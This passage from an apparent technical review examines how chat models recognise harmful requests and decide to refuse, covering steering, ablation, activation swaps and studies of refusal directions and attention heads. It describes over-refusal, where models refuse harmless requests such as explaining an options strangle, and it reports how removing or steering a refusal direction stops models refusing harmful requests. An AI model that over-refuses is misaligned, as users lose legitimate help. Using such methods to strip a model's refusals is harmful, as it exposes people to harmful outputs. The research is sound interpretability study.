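Belinkov attributes the problem to training the probe separately, after the model. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that the model's states correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property. Experiments that intervene on the states have given mixed results. In one study that Belinkov reviews, using a probe to adjust a language model's states improved its predictions on sentences that test subject–verb agreement. In another, removing properties that probes could read well did not always harm the model's predictions much.

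### Steering and the damage it can do

In a steering experiment, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the model's state and observe how the reply changes. The toy gate of the previous section shows what to expect. With k = 2 and b = 7.8, the logarithm of 0, at a score of 4.8, gives g = 0.86, so the model declines. Subtracting d once moves the state from (4, 3) to (3.4, 2.2) and lowers the score to 3.8. The effect grows with each further step:

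| Multiple of d subtracted | Score | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.01 |

A dose-response is a graded relation between the size of a push and the size of its effect. It is more convincing than a result at one strength, which researchers might have found by trying many strengths and keeping the best.

With weak routing (k = 0.2), the same request starts at g = 0.001, and the model answers no matter how much of d the researchers subtract. Adding enough of d would eventually make it decline, but g reaches one half only at a score of 39, which is about six times the average for invalid requests and higher than any ordinary request would produce. A steering effect that requires such a large change does not show that the gate works in normal use.

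Any large enough push can change a reply, so researchers repeat the experiment with a push of the same length in a random direction. In the toy example, a push along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) leaves the score at 4.8. If random pushes change the replies as much as pushes along d, d has no special role. Du and Hu subtract the effect of a random direction from their main steering results. A random direction can be too easy a comparison, because a model's states may hardly vary along it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) therefore also uses random directions along which the states vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction.

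Steering experiments are most likely to mislead when the steering damages the model's output. If a model repeats one word or produces nonsense, a classifier that doesn't check for broken text may count this as declining to answer. In one of Du and Hu's conditions, strong steering seemed to make Mistral-7B treat answerable reading-comprehension questions as unanswerable, an effect of 34 percentage points. The effect fell to 4 points after they added a check for broken text.

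Interventions often work only within a narrow range of strengths. Frank subtracted a multiple of each state's component along the political direction in Qwen3-8B. At a multiple of 2 most refusals remained, at 8 they had disappeared, and at 20 the text became less coherent. Frank calls this ablation, but only a multiple of 1 removes the component exactly. A multiple of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large, so the experiment is closer to strong steering.

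Du and Hu add their direction at every step of generation, including while the model writes its reply. Their steering can therefore show that the direction influences whether the model answers, but not that the model decides before its first word. To test that, researchers would change the model's internal state only while it processes the request.

### Removing a component

A state or component is sufficient for a behaviour if introducing it alone produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. Adding d to valid requests tests whether d is sufficient for declining. Ablation removes a direction or switches off a component to test whether it is necessary.

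To ablate d in the state (4, 3), researchers subtract 4.8 × d, which leaves (1.12, −0.84) with a score of 0. Valid requests score 1.4 on average, so 0 is not a neutral value. Setting a whole component's output to zero has the same drawback, and *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that it takes the model outside its normal states by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to insert the average over a dataset, which in the toy case would be a score of 3.9.

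Removing a direction may also leave the information in place. Jiang gives the example of a state that records the same fact twice, as (y, y), and a probe that reads the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y. The model's performance collapses if it relies on the first number and stays the same if it relies on the second, but neither outcome shows how the model would behave without the information. Jiang tested this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In every case, a probe refitted after the ablation recovered its original accuracy.

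Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. Models that had seemed not to need the information therefore depended on it heavily. The method cannot rule out that information survives in a nonlinear form, and it is not yet known how well the result carries over to large chat models.

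Other components can also compensate for a removed one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters while it recalled facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct word than it had before. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the word's score by less than the layer's direct contribution, which the researchers had expected to be the minimum drop. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete repair after removing single heads, especially in later layers. Heimersheim and Nanda report that backup components make up for about 70% of what was lost. A head that adds 10 to the score for "Undefined" could then appear to add only 3.

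Suppose two heads both detect that a divisor is zero, and either one is enough to make the model decline. Ablating one of them has no effect because the other still makes the model decline, so an experiment that removes heads one at a time would miss both. If instead the model declines only when both heads are active, removing either one stops it from declining, but activating only one does not make it decline. Heimersheim and Nanda use such cases to show that necessity and sufficiency need separate tests.

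### Swapping activity between two requests

An interchange test avoids artificial values by copying a component's activity from one real request to another. Researchers run the model on 84 ÷ 0 and on 84 ÷ 7 and save one head's output from each run. To test necessity, they rerun 84 ÷ 0 with the head's output from 84 ÷ 7 and check whether the model stops declining. To test sufficiency, they rerun 84 ÷ 7 with the output from 84 ÷ 0 and check whether the model now declines. They change nothing else, so any difference in the result comes from what the head does differently for the two requests.

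This precision is valuable in large models, where many components contribute to the decision. *How Alignment Routes* found that ablating a single head had up to 58 times less effect in the larger models it examined than in smaller models of the same family, while swaps still identified candidate heads. But such experiments often measure a shift in next-token scores, and a small shift can leave the reply unchanged. To meet the third condition, a swap has to change the reply from answering to declining, or the reverse.

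A component can also pass the sufficiency test without being a gate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head passes on the word "Nobel", and a later neuron turns the combination into the score for "Prize". Copying the neuron's activity into a run on other words is enough to restore "Prize", because that activity already reflects the head's output. In the extreme case, copying the whole final vector from a run on 84 ÷ 0 into a run on 84 ÷ 7 would make the model output "Undefined" even if it had no gate, because that vector determines the first word of the reply.

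Researchers can run a better test by swapping states between different kinds of operation. Suppose a model wrongly declines to compute the curl of (−y, x, 0), and researchers replace its suspected gate state with the state from when it solved 84 ÷ 7. If the state is a gate, the model should now give the correct curl, (0, 0, 2). If it gives 12, the swapped state carried the answer to 84 ÷ 7 rather than a general signal to answer.

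### Tracing the path to a word

Direct logit attribution and attribution graphs show the path by which a component might affect the reply. They help researchers decide what to swap in an interchange, which is a stronger test of whether the component controls the reply.

A logit is a next-token score before the softmax. Direct logit attribution divides the difference between two logits among the components that write to the residual stream. If "Undefined" scores 3 points higher than "0", for example, one late head may account for 2.5 of these points, a feed-forward layer for 1.0 and all other components together for −0.5. The shares add up only if researchers hold the model's final rescaling step fixed. The result also depends on the chosen words, so a comparison of "Undefined" with "0" could miss a model that declines with "There is no such curl".

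The method counts only what a component adds directly to the final scores, so a gate that acts mainly through later components will have a small share. *How Alignment Routes* identifies one head in Qwen3-8B as a gate. That head directly contributes less than 1 per cent of the refusal signal, yet swapping its activity measurably weakens the signal.

An attribution graph also includes the intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues draw these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku from the features of their cross-layer transcoder. Each node is a feature active on a given prompt, and each link shows how much one feature directly raises or lowers another. A graph for 84 ÷ 0 might lead from "zero as divisor" through a more general feature for undefined operations to the word "Undefined". The method takes the attention weights as given, so it would not explain why a head attended to the divisor. Because the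 transcoder only imitates the feed-forward layers, a graph is a hypothesis about how the model handles one prompt. Researchers can test this hypothesis by suppressing or strengthening the graph's features in the original model.

### A checklist for the four conditions

| Condition for a gate | Test | Result that counts against a gate |
|---|---|---|
| The model computes the state from the request | Compare matched pairs, then score a kind of operation that played no part in finding the direction | The score is at chance for the new operation, or rises whenever a zero appears |
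| The state has its value before the answer begins | Read and change the state only during the pass over the request, or before the end of the reasoning in a reasoning model | The reply changes only if the push continues while the model writes it |
| Changing this state alone switches the model between answering and declining | Swap the state in both directions, steer at several strengths alongside random directions, and classify whole replies | Random pushes work equally well, the text breaks down, or only the word "Undefined" becomes more likely |
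| The same state has this effect across many contents | Copy the state from one kind of operation to another | Each operation needs its own state, or the model gives the answer to the other request |

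## Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

A chat model that refuses to write an advertisement for mixing bleach and ammonia may compute both that the request is harmful and that it will not answer. The two usually go together, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. If they are the same internal state, recognising harm is itself the gate. But if they are separate, the gate comes later, and a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it.

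### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the internal states at the template tokens after the instruction, once for 128 harmful instructions and once for 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is the safety-refusal direction. They found that this one direction controlled refusal in all 13 models. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless instructions, and removing it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones.

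With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction may represent harmfulness, so that the model treated yoga as dangerous. Or it may only trigger a refusal, after which the model wrote the kind of reason that usually follows one. The wording isn't enough to tell which, because the refusal was already part of the input when the model wrote the reason.

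The way the researchers found the direction also can't show whether it represents harmfulness or refusal. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful instructions in such a comparison and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal, much as comparing 84 ÷ 0 with 84 ÷ 7 mixes invalidity with the digit zero. To separate them, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

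### Two tokens, two judgements

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds of exception for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They read the models' states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction, but the models refused less often without the template tokens. Llama 3 refused 96 per cent of harmful instructions in its normal format and 58.9 per cent when no template tokens followed the instruction. In the other two models the rate fell by about 15 and 17 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues took this as a hint that the models register harm by the end of the instruction and form the refusal only afterwards.

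To check, they computed two average states at each token and layer, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it answered. They then measured which average the exceptions resembled more, using the difference between two cosine similarities:

| Exception | Closer at the last instruction token to | Closer at the last template token to |
|---|---|---|
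| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful requests that it refused | Harmless requests that it answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless requests that it answered | Harmful requests that it refused |

The exceptions are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They group by whether the request is harmful at the first token, which is the last token of the instruction, and by whether the model refuses at the second. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. The researchers also examined the two tokens before the end of the instruction and the other template tokens. Both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last instruction token.

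These are averages, and individual requests can fall on the wrong side. The exceptions also differ from the reference requests in ways other than the model's reply. The models refused almost everything in two standard sets of harmful instructions, so the researchers had to look for answered ones in a third set with a wider range of topics. Such differences could partly explain the pattern, so it still needs to be tested with experiments that change the model's state.

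Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from average activations at the last instruction token and a safety-refusal direction from those at the last template token. Adding either direction to the models' activations made them refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94 per cent of cases and the safety-refusal direction in up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models, which suggests that a stronger signal of harm does not always lead to refusal.

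The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, roughly six times what random directions would typically give, so they are weakly related. Because both can cause refusals, researchers cannot tell from a refusal which of the two judgements they have changed.

### The reply-inversion task

To separate recognising harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues presented an instruction to the model as something a user wants and asked whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" is a typical opening for a helpful reply and "No" resembles a refusal, so a model that judges an instruction harmful has to answer with the word associated with compliance.

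| Instruction | Reply without steering | Change to the internal state | Reply that the change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Towards harmfulness | "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Towards refusal | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Away from harmfulness | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Away from refusal | "Certainly" |

The first two rows differ, which shows that the two directions are not the same thing measured at two places. The evidence is causal because the prompt text is identical in both rows and only the internal state differs. It also rules out one simple explanation of the earlier steering result, that the harmfulness direction just promotes words of refusal, because that would have kept the answer at "No".

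The second row is weaker evidence than the first. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, but they added the safety-refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the template tokens. At the template tokens, the safety-refusal direction could push the model directly towards "No", which would hide any increase in how harmful the instruction seemed. A further experiment on Qwen2 reduces this worry, because applying the direction to the instruction tokens alone hardly changed the answers, and a direction that carried harmfulness should have changed them. The researchers also worded the question differently for different models, because the smaller ones sometimes ignored it and responded to the original instruction.

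Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that steering along a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of the judgements of Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent of those of Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result failed a stricter check that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length. In that check, the harm direction reversed no judgements and moved the replies towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues found the expected pattern in the older Llama 3 8B, but the causal evidence is strongest for the Qwen models, and even in Qwen2.5-14B two thirds of the judgements did not change.

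Describing harmfulness as a single direction is also a simplification. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of risk in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding figure for safety-refusal directions was 0.89. Reversing this harmfulness direction made the model judge requests in the same category harmless in every case. Reversing the adult-content direction worked equally well on those requests, but reversing the political-campaigning direction worked in 32 per cent of cases. The model therefore seems to recognise harm through several partly overlapping judgements that lead to a more uniform refusal, as one would expect if many detectors feed a shared gate.

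*HARC* (2026) also finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

### How much of the judgement reaches the refusal

If recognition and refusal are separate, something has to carry information from one to the other. Reblitz-Richardson studied how much information is passed on in OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. A chat model can distinguish many morally good actions from bad ones, and its refusals might depend on all of that information or only on a narrow signal of harm.

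The main experiment is an interchange test on OLMo-3. It uses pairs of requests such as a plan to embezzle an employer's money and a plan to handle that money honestly. Copying the internal state from one request to the other changes two quantities, the state's position along the safety-refusal direction and its position along a direction for moral judgement (approving or disapproving). Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the state that lies along a few directions that separate moral from neutral texts, and measured how much of each change remained:

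| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral directions keeps increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stops growing after three. A single harm direction transfers 0.33 of the effect on refusal, slightly more than all 16 moral directions together, and random directions transfer almost nothing. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a harm signal and uses little of the model's wider moral knowledge.

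The flat refusal column appeared in both the original 23 pairs and a further 19, but the gap between the columns is less certain. A 95 per cent interval for a related measure of the gap runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The study had 42 pairs and, by its own estimate, would need about 140 to determine whether the gap exists. The experiment also measured internal positions, not replies. OLMo-3 refuses only about 17 per cent of requests at the most harmful level of a graded test, so there is little refusal behaviour to explain.

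At layer 12 of Llama 3.1, by contrast, the moral directions transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while a single harm direction transferred 0.59 of the effect on refusal, so refusal in that model appears to draw on moral content broadly. For Qwen2.5, with 19 pairs, the figures were 0.54 for the moral directions and 0.38 for the harm direction. This rules out a pure harm signal but does not show whether refusal uses as much moral content as judgement does. In GPT-OSS, the safety-refusal direction resembles the harm direction, with a cosine of 0.49 during the model's reasoning, but there was no interchange test. The causal evidence for the "slice" in the paper's title therefore comes from only one model.

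Training probably creates much of the connection between recognition and refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions. They trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests and measured how much each component raised the scores of typical refusal words relative to compliance words. The probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and tuning did not make it consistently easier to detect. In all 18 pairs, however, tuning strengthened the feed-forward layers' push towards refusal words on harmful requests relative to harmless ones.

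The chat template could have affected this comparison, because the main measurements used it only for the tuned models. Weng and colleagues therefore gave both models the same input in six pairs, and the increase remained. Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo-3 fit the same account. After tuning, the model's moral directions have a cosine of about 0.76 with their earlier versions, but its safety-refusal direction has a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction that separates the same requests in the base model.

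### The same harm signal in six languages

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. The model may not recognise the harm in the second language, or it may recognise the harm but still not refuse. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined this question in Sarvam-30B, an open mixture-of-experts reasoning model. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

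Each language's harm axis is the difference between the model's average states on harmful and harmless prompts. At layer 11, the English axis had an average cosine of 0.90 with those of the Indian languages, which had a cosine of 0.95 with each other, so the model represents harm in almost the same way in all six languages. But the signal was weaker in the Indian languages. Their axes were only 22 to 25 units long, compared with 37.4 for English, and probes for harm were about 7 percentage points less accurate. This weaker signal could explain some of the missing refusals.

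Kompella and Mahajan then compared the model's states at the point of the verdict between replies that refused and replies that complied. The difference between these states had a cosine with the harm axis of at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. The change that accompanies refusal is therefore nearly perpendicular to the model's signal for harm.

One direction can causally affect another even when the two are perpendicular, like d and e in the earlier example. If a component measures a request's projection on d and adds that multiple of e, a harmful request with a projection of 6.4 gets 6.4 × e, and a harmless one with a projection of 1.4 gets 1.4 × e. The added vectors differ only along e, but their sizes depend entirely on the projection on d. A cosine near zero therefore shows that recognition and refusal are different states, but not whether one causes the other.

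Steering suggests that recognising harm leads Sarvam-30B to refuse. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful Indian-language prompts that the model had answered, and added the harm axis at layer 10 while it generated a new reply. The model refused 65 per cent of them, with a 95 per cent interval from 50 to 78. Adding the same axis made it refuse only 4 per cent of harmless prompts, and adding a random vector of equal length made it refuse about 13 per cent of the harmful ones. Adding the refusal direction produced at most one refusal in five attempts, unlike in the models that Arditi and colleagues studied.

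The researchers had to repeat the push at every step of generation, because a push at a single step lost its effect on refusal words before the last layer. The result shows that a stronger harm signal can cause a refusal. Like Du and Hu's steering, it does not show that the model decides before its first word. The language gap also appears in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28 per cent of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7 per cent in English. Kompella and Mahajan note that the near-perpendicular geometry may be specific to Sarvam-30B.

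### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Llama 3 8B refused to explain how to strangle options to make the most money, although a strangle is a standard trade in financial options. It also refused to explain the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company. Zhao and colleagues took both questions from XSTest, a collection of prompts in which words like "kill" and "strangle" have harmless meanings. When a model over-refuses, either it has wrongly recognised the request as harmful, or it has recognised the request as harmless and refused anyway.

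Results from Zhao and colleagues support the second explanation. In Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused had much lower harmfulness scores than harmful requests. The researchers used this score as a classifier, labelling a request harmful when its score was positive. The classifier correctly labelled 100 per cent of these refused requests as harmless in Llama 2, 91.6 per cent in Qwen2 and 78.5 per cent in Llama 3. This suggests that the models usually recognise these requests as harmless but refuse them anyway, although in Llama 3 recognition may be at fault in about a fifth of cases.

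The score may have labelled the over-refused prompts harmless partly because their style resembled that of the harmless examples used for the averages. The researchers drew some of those examples from XSTest prompts that the models had answered, and the over-refused prompts also come from XSTest. The score can also miss harm in unfamiliar text, and a score that misses much real harm will label many harmless requests correctly too. In Qwen2, the score detected only 21.5 per cent of sexual content in a moderation dataset from OpenAI, and 94.1 per cent after the researchers added a few examples of that kind.

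A model's internal states can contain the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one that uses alarming words. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tested this on XSTest prompts matched for surface wording. A classifier given only surface features reached an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, while a harm probe on the internal states of Falcon-Mamba-7B reached 0.95. The paper chose this model because it has no attention heads, so the figure does not carry over directly to transformers.

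Weng and colleagues found that over-refused requests had higher recognition scores than harmless requests that the models answered normally, and usually a stronger push towards refusal as well. This is compatible with the finding of Zhao and colleagues, because the two groups made different comparisons. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a request lies closer to harmful or to harmless ones, while Weng and colleagues tested whether it scores higher than other harmless requests. In the toy example, where the two averages were 6.4 and 1.4 and the midpoint 3.9, an over-refused request might score 3.0, which is on the harmless side but well above the harmless average.

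Whether the model then refuses depends on how much evidence it takes to close the gate. With the earlier settings of k = 2 and b = 7.8, a score of 3.0 gives g = 0.14, and the model answers. If training had lowered b to 5, the same score would give g = 0.73, and the model would refuse, while an average harmless request would still give only 0.10. In that case the recognition score would be slightly raised but still correct, and the error would be that the gate closes too easily.

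Some wording may instead trigger refusal without the model first recognising the request as harmful. Harmful requests in training data contain many harmless words, and a model may learn to associate these with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) isolated such wording by deleting the explicitly harmful words from training examples. Harmless requests that a model refused were closer to the remaining wording in its internal states than those it accepted. This is consistent with a learned association, but closeness alone doesn't show that the remaining wording causes the refusals.

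The kind of task matters too. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas into French. Another of their examples is decrypting "ZKROH EXW WKRXJK UHG ZLQH", which gives "whole but though red wine" when each letter moves back three places. That text contains no alarming word, so a keyword cannot be the cause of a refusal, though the request to break a cipher might be.

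Maskey and colleagues found that over-refused requests stay close to answered requests of the same task and don't move into a shared region with refused harmful ones. The direction from answered to over-refused requests also varied with the task. Its average cosine with the safety-refusal direction was 0.41 at layer 17, so the two kinds of refusal overlap only partly. These results agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the model doesn't represent over-refused requests as harmful, but not with their finding that such requests resemble refused harmful ones just before the reply. The difference may come from the prompts. Translation and decryption requests produce very different internal states whether the model answers or refuses, and this can hide a smaller shift towards refusal that a comparison of just two averages would detect.

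A reasoning model's written reasoning can also misjudge whether a request is harmful. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the start of GPT-OSS's reasoning, falsely claiming that the request would assist a harmful act, and the model then refused all seven harmless requests in the test.

A version of the reply-inversion task could help locate the mistake in ordinary over-refusals. Researchers could ask a model that refuses the question about strangling options whether that question could cause harm. An answer of "Certainly" would suggest that the mistake lies in recognising harm. "No" would be ambiguous, because a model inclined to refuse might answer "No" for that reason alone. The test would therefore also need to ask whether the question is harmless. "Certainly" would then be the correct answer, and an inclination to refuse would push the model towards the wrong one.

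## Where and when a refusal is decided in the network

*How Alignment Routes* claims to have found part of the link between recognition and refusal. In Qwen3-8B, one attention head at layer 17 reads the political signal that forms just before it, and heads at layers 22 and 23 amplify its output. Gregory Frank, who wrote the paper, calls the layer-17 head a gate, which makes the paper a good case for asking whether a single component can decide a reply.

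### From 1,152 heads to one

Frank used 120 pairs of political questions on 15 topics. For example, the control for "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" is "Is Vladimir Putin a dictator?" Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads (32 in each of 36 layers), and Frank used three tests to narrow them down.

The first was direct logit attribution, which compared refusal words with the first word of the control answer. The head at layer 17 has a share of less than 1 per cent and ranks only around 300th, so it would never have been found by attribution alone.

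The second test was a strong form of ablation. Frank subtracted five times each head's component along one direction and measured how much more likely the control answer became after the sensitive question. The head with the largest effect on the full set of questions was one of the amplifiers at layer 22.

The third test swapped activations between the two questions of each pair, for the ten heads that had ranked highest in the second test on a smaller set of questions. A head that starts the process should show both necessity and sufficiency, while an amplifier should show necessity but little sufficiency, because it boosts a signal that other components start. The head at layer 17 was the strongest candidate on the two measures together, with a necessity of 1.127 per cent and a sufficiency of 0.336 per cent.

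Frank then switched this head off and repeated the attribution for six later heads. The contributions of five fell by between 5 and 26 per cent, and the sixth's rose. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, switching it off suppressed the later heads by an average of 10.5 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent when ten random heads at similar depths were switched off instead. The most influential random head reached 7.7 per cent, so the difference between the candidate and an ordinary head is real but modest.

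Only the three tests together identify the head. Attribution points to late heads, ablation points to an amplifier, and interchange takes too much computation to run easily on every head. But the candidates for each test came from the results of the one before. Frank never ran the interchange on the other 1,142 heads, and some of them may also start the process.

### What a necessity of 1.1 per cent means

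The interchange test measures the probability the model assigns to the opening of its own control answer. Suppose the first few words of the answer about Putin have a negative log-probability of 0.5 nats per token after the question about Putin and 5.5 nats after the question about Xi, a gap of 5 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and each extra nat makes a token about 2.7 times less likely.) A necessity of 1.127 per cent means swapping in the head's activity from the Putin question closes 0.056 nats of this gap, which makes each of those tokens about 6 per cent more likely. The opposite swap, at 0.336 per cent, makes them about 2 per cent less likely.

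These effects are small but not random. Frank flipped the signs of the measured effects at random 10,000 times, and no draw gave a combined effect as large as the observed one, even when he took the best of the ten heads in each draw.

The percentage may understate the head's effect. The name "Vladimir Putin" is unlikely in any reply about Xi Jinping, even a frank and factual one, so much of the gap is unrelated to the model's policy, and even a head that fully controlled refusal would close only part of it. Redundancy can also hide a head's role. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found refusal features in two other models that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones, so a low necessity for a single part is hard to interpret.

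Two other results suggest that the head is one entry to a distributed process. With the head switched off, the five amplifiers that weakened kept between 74 and 95 per cent of their contribution to refusal, so most of what they write doesn't depend on it. The more direct evidence comes from replies. Frank tested Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model with a similar candidate head, on harmful requests. Human raters, who didn't know which intervention had produced each reply, counted refusals in samples of 33:

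| Intervention in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| Candidate head alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the candidate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads spread over several layers | 8 of 33 |

The candidate head fails the third condition for a gate, because changing it alone does not switch the model from declining to answering. No comparable count exists for the head in Qwen3-8B, where the evidence consists of changes in probabilities and attributions. Such internal measures cannot simply replace observed replies. Across the interventions in Phi-4-mini, an internal measure of the sensitive signal correlated with refusal at 0.43, but within each intervention the correlation was −0.09, indistinguishable from zero.

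Frank has softened the claim accordingly. The abstract of *How Alignment Routes* in the ICML 2026 listing calls the gate "causally necessary", but the latest version describes it as "an upstream trigger, not a self-contained refusal mechanism", which fits the evidence better.

A distributed process can still contain a gate, because a gate is defined as a state of the network rather than a component. Many heads and feed-forward layers could together set the model's activation along one direction, which could then control the reply. The safety-refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues is a better candidate for such a state than any single head, since changing it switched 13 models between refusing and answering.

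### Varying the signal that the head reads

Frank also changed the political signal itself, without altering the head. Weakening the signal step by step reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on Tiananmen Square, the only topic on which it had refused every question, from eight out of eight to none. Across the political questions, the replies seemed to move from refusal through evasion to factual answers. Three language models assigned these labels, and all three agreed on 76 per cent of 2,400 replies. Frank treats the intermediate stages as exploratory, because human raters checked only whether a reply was a refusal.

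Strengthening the signal on the control questions made the model refuse, but not for every topic. The refusal rate reached 75 per cent for controls matched to questions about Xinjiang and 50 per cent for those matched to questions about internet censorship. The model never refused the Hong Kong controls and gave slanted answers instead. The same signal can therefore lead to either refusals or slanted answers, which would not be expected from a gate that can only be open or closed.

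An automatic classifier counted only nine refusals among Qwen3-8B's replies to the 120 sensitive questions, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. All eight replies about Hong Kong were factual. Most of the measurements behind the supposed refusal gate therefore come from questions that the model answered in some form. The number of refusals also depends on the rater. In a separate run of 120 replies, an automatic check again found nine refusals, but one human rater marked 22 and another marked 44.

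### Looking for the same circuit elsewhere

Frank screened twelve models from six developers, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The best candidate in each had a necessity of between 1.0 and 8.4 per cent. Four model families allow a comparison between a smaller and a larger member:

| Family | Smaller model: necessity | Smaller model: depth | Larger model: necessity | Larger model: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
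| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B) | 8.4% | 50% | 1.9% | 90% |
| Phi-4 (3.8B, 14B) | 3.4% | 33% | 2.6% | 79% |
| Qwen3 (8B, 32B) | 1.1% | 47% | 3.2% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B, 72B) | 2.4% | 89% | 1.3% | 99% |

Depth is the head's layer as a share of all layers. According to the ICML abstract, small models have single heads where large models have bands of heads across adjacent layers, which would explain why changing one head has less effect in large models. The head at 99 per cent of the depth of Qwen2.5-72B has almost no layers after it in which other heads could amplify its signal, so it may play a different role from the head in the middle of Qwen3-8B.

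Only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B went through all the tests, including the one that switches off the candidate trigger, and their results were uneven. When Frank removed the candidate trigger in Phi-4-mini, three of five later heads clearly weakened, but the strongest amplifier contributed more. In Gemma-2-2B, two later heads weakened and a third strengthened. Changing the whole band of heads in Gemma reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29.

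Frank funded the research himself and relied on volunteers to rate the replies. No independent group appears to have repeated the search. The closest later study is *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which also divides refusal between two groups of attention heads. Its detection heads attend more to a harmful word than to a neutral one in the same sentence, and its refusal heads write a refusal signal while the model generates the reply. This supports the idea that refusal happens in stages, but it doesn't confirm Frank's trigger because the study defines its heads by different criteria.

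Attention heads may also be only part of the mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, swapping the most important feed-forward layers changed Frank's internal signal by 5.2 to 8.7 units, while swapping the layer-17 head changed it by about 2. Weng and colleagues found a similar division in their wider comparison, where early attention makes harmful and harmless requests easier to separate and late feed-forward layers add most to the scores of refusal words. Altering early attention shifted the model's final tendency to refuse. Restoring the later feed-forward layers to their original activity undid much more of this shift than restoring later attention did.

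*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that feed-forward layers write towards refusal on harmful and harmless requests alike, and that attention supplies most of the difference between the two. The disagreement may arise because that paper uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. If a feed-forward layer wrote in the same direction on every request but three times as strongly on harmful ones, its cosine similarity would stay the same. The scores for refusal words that Weng and colleagues measured would change.

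*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* found that a single rotation maps a transformer's refusal direction into the internal states of Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention, and that the direction still controls refusal there. The two designs share this direction but use different components to write it, so an attention head cannot be the general form of a refusal gate.

### Neurons that are necessary but not sufficient

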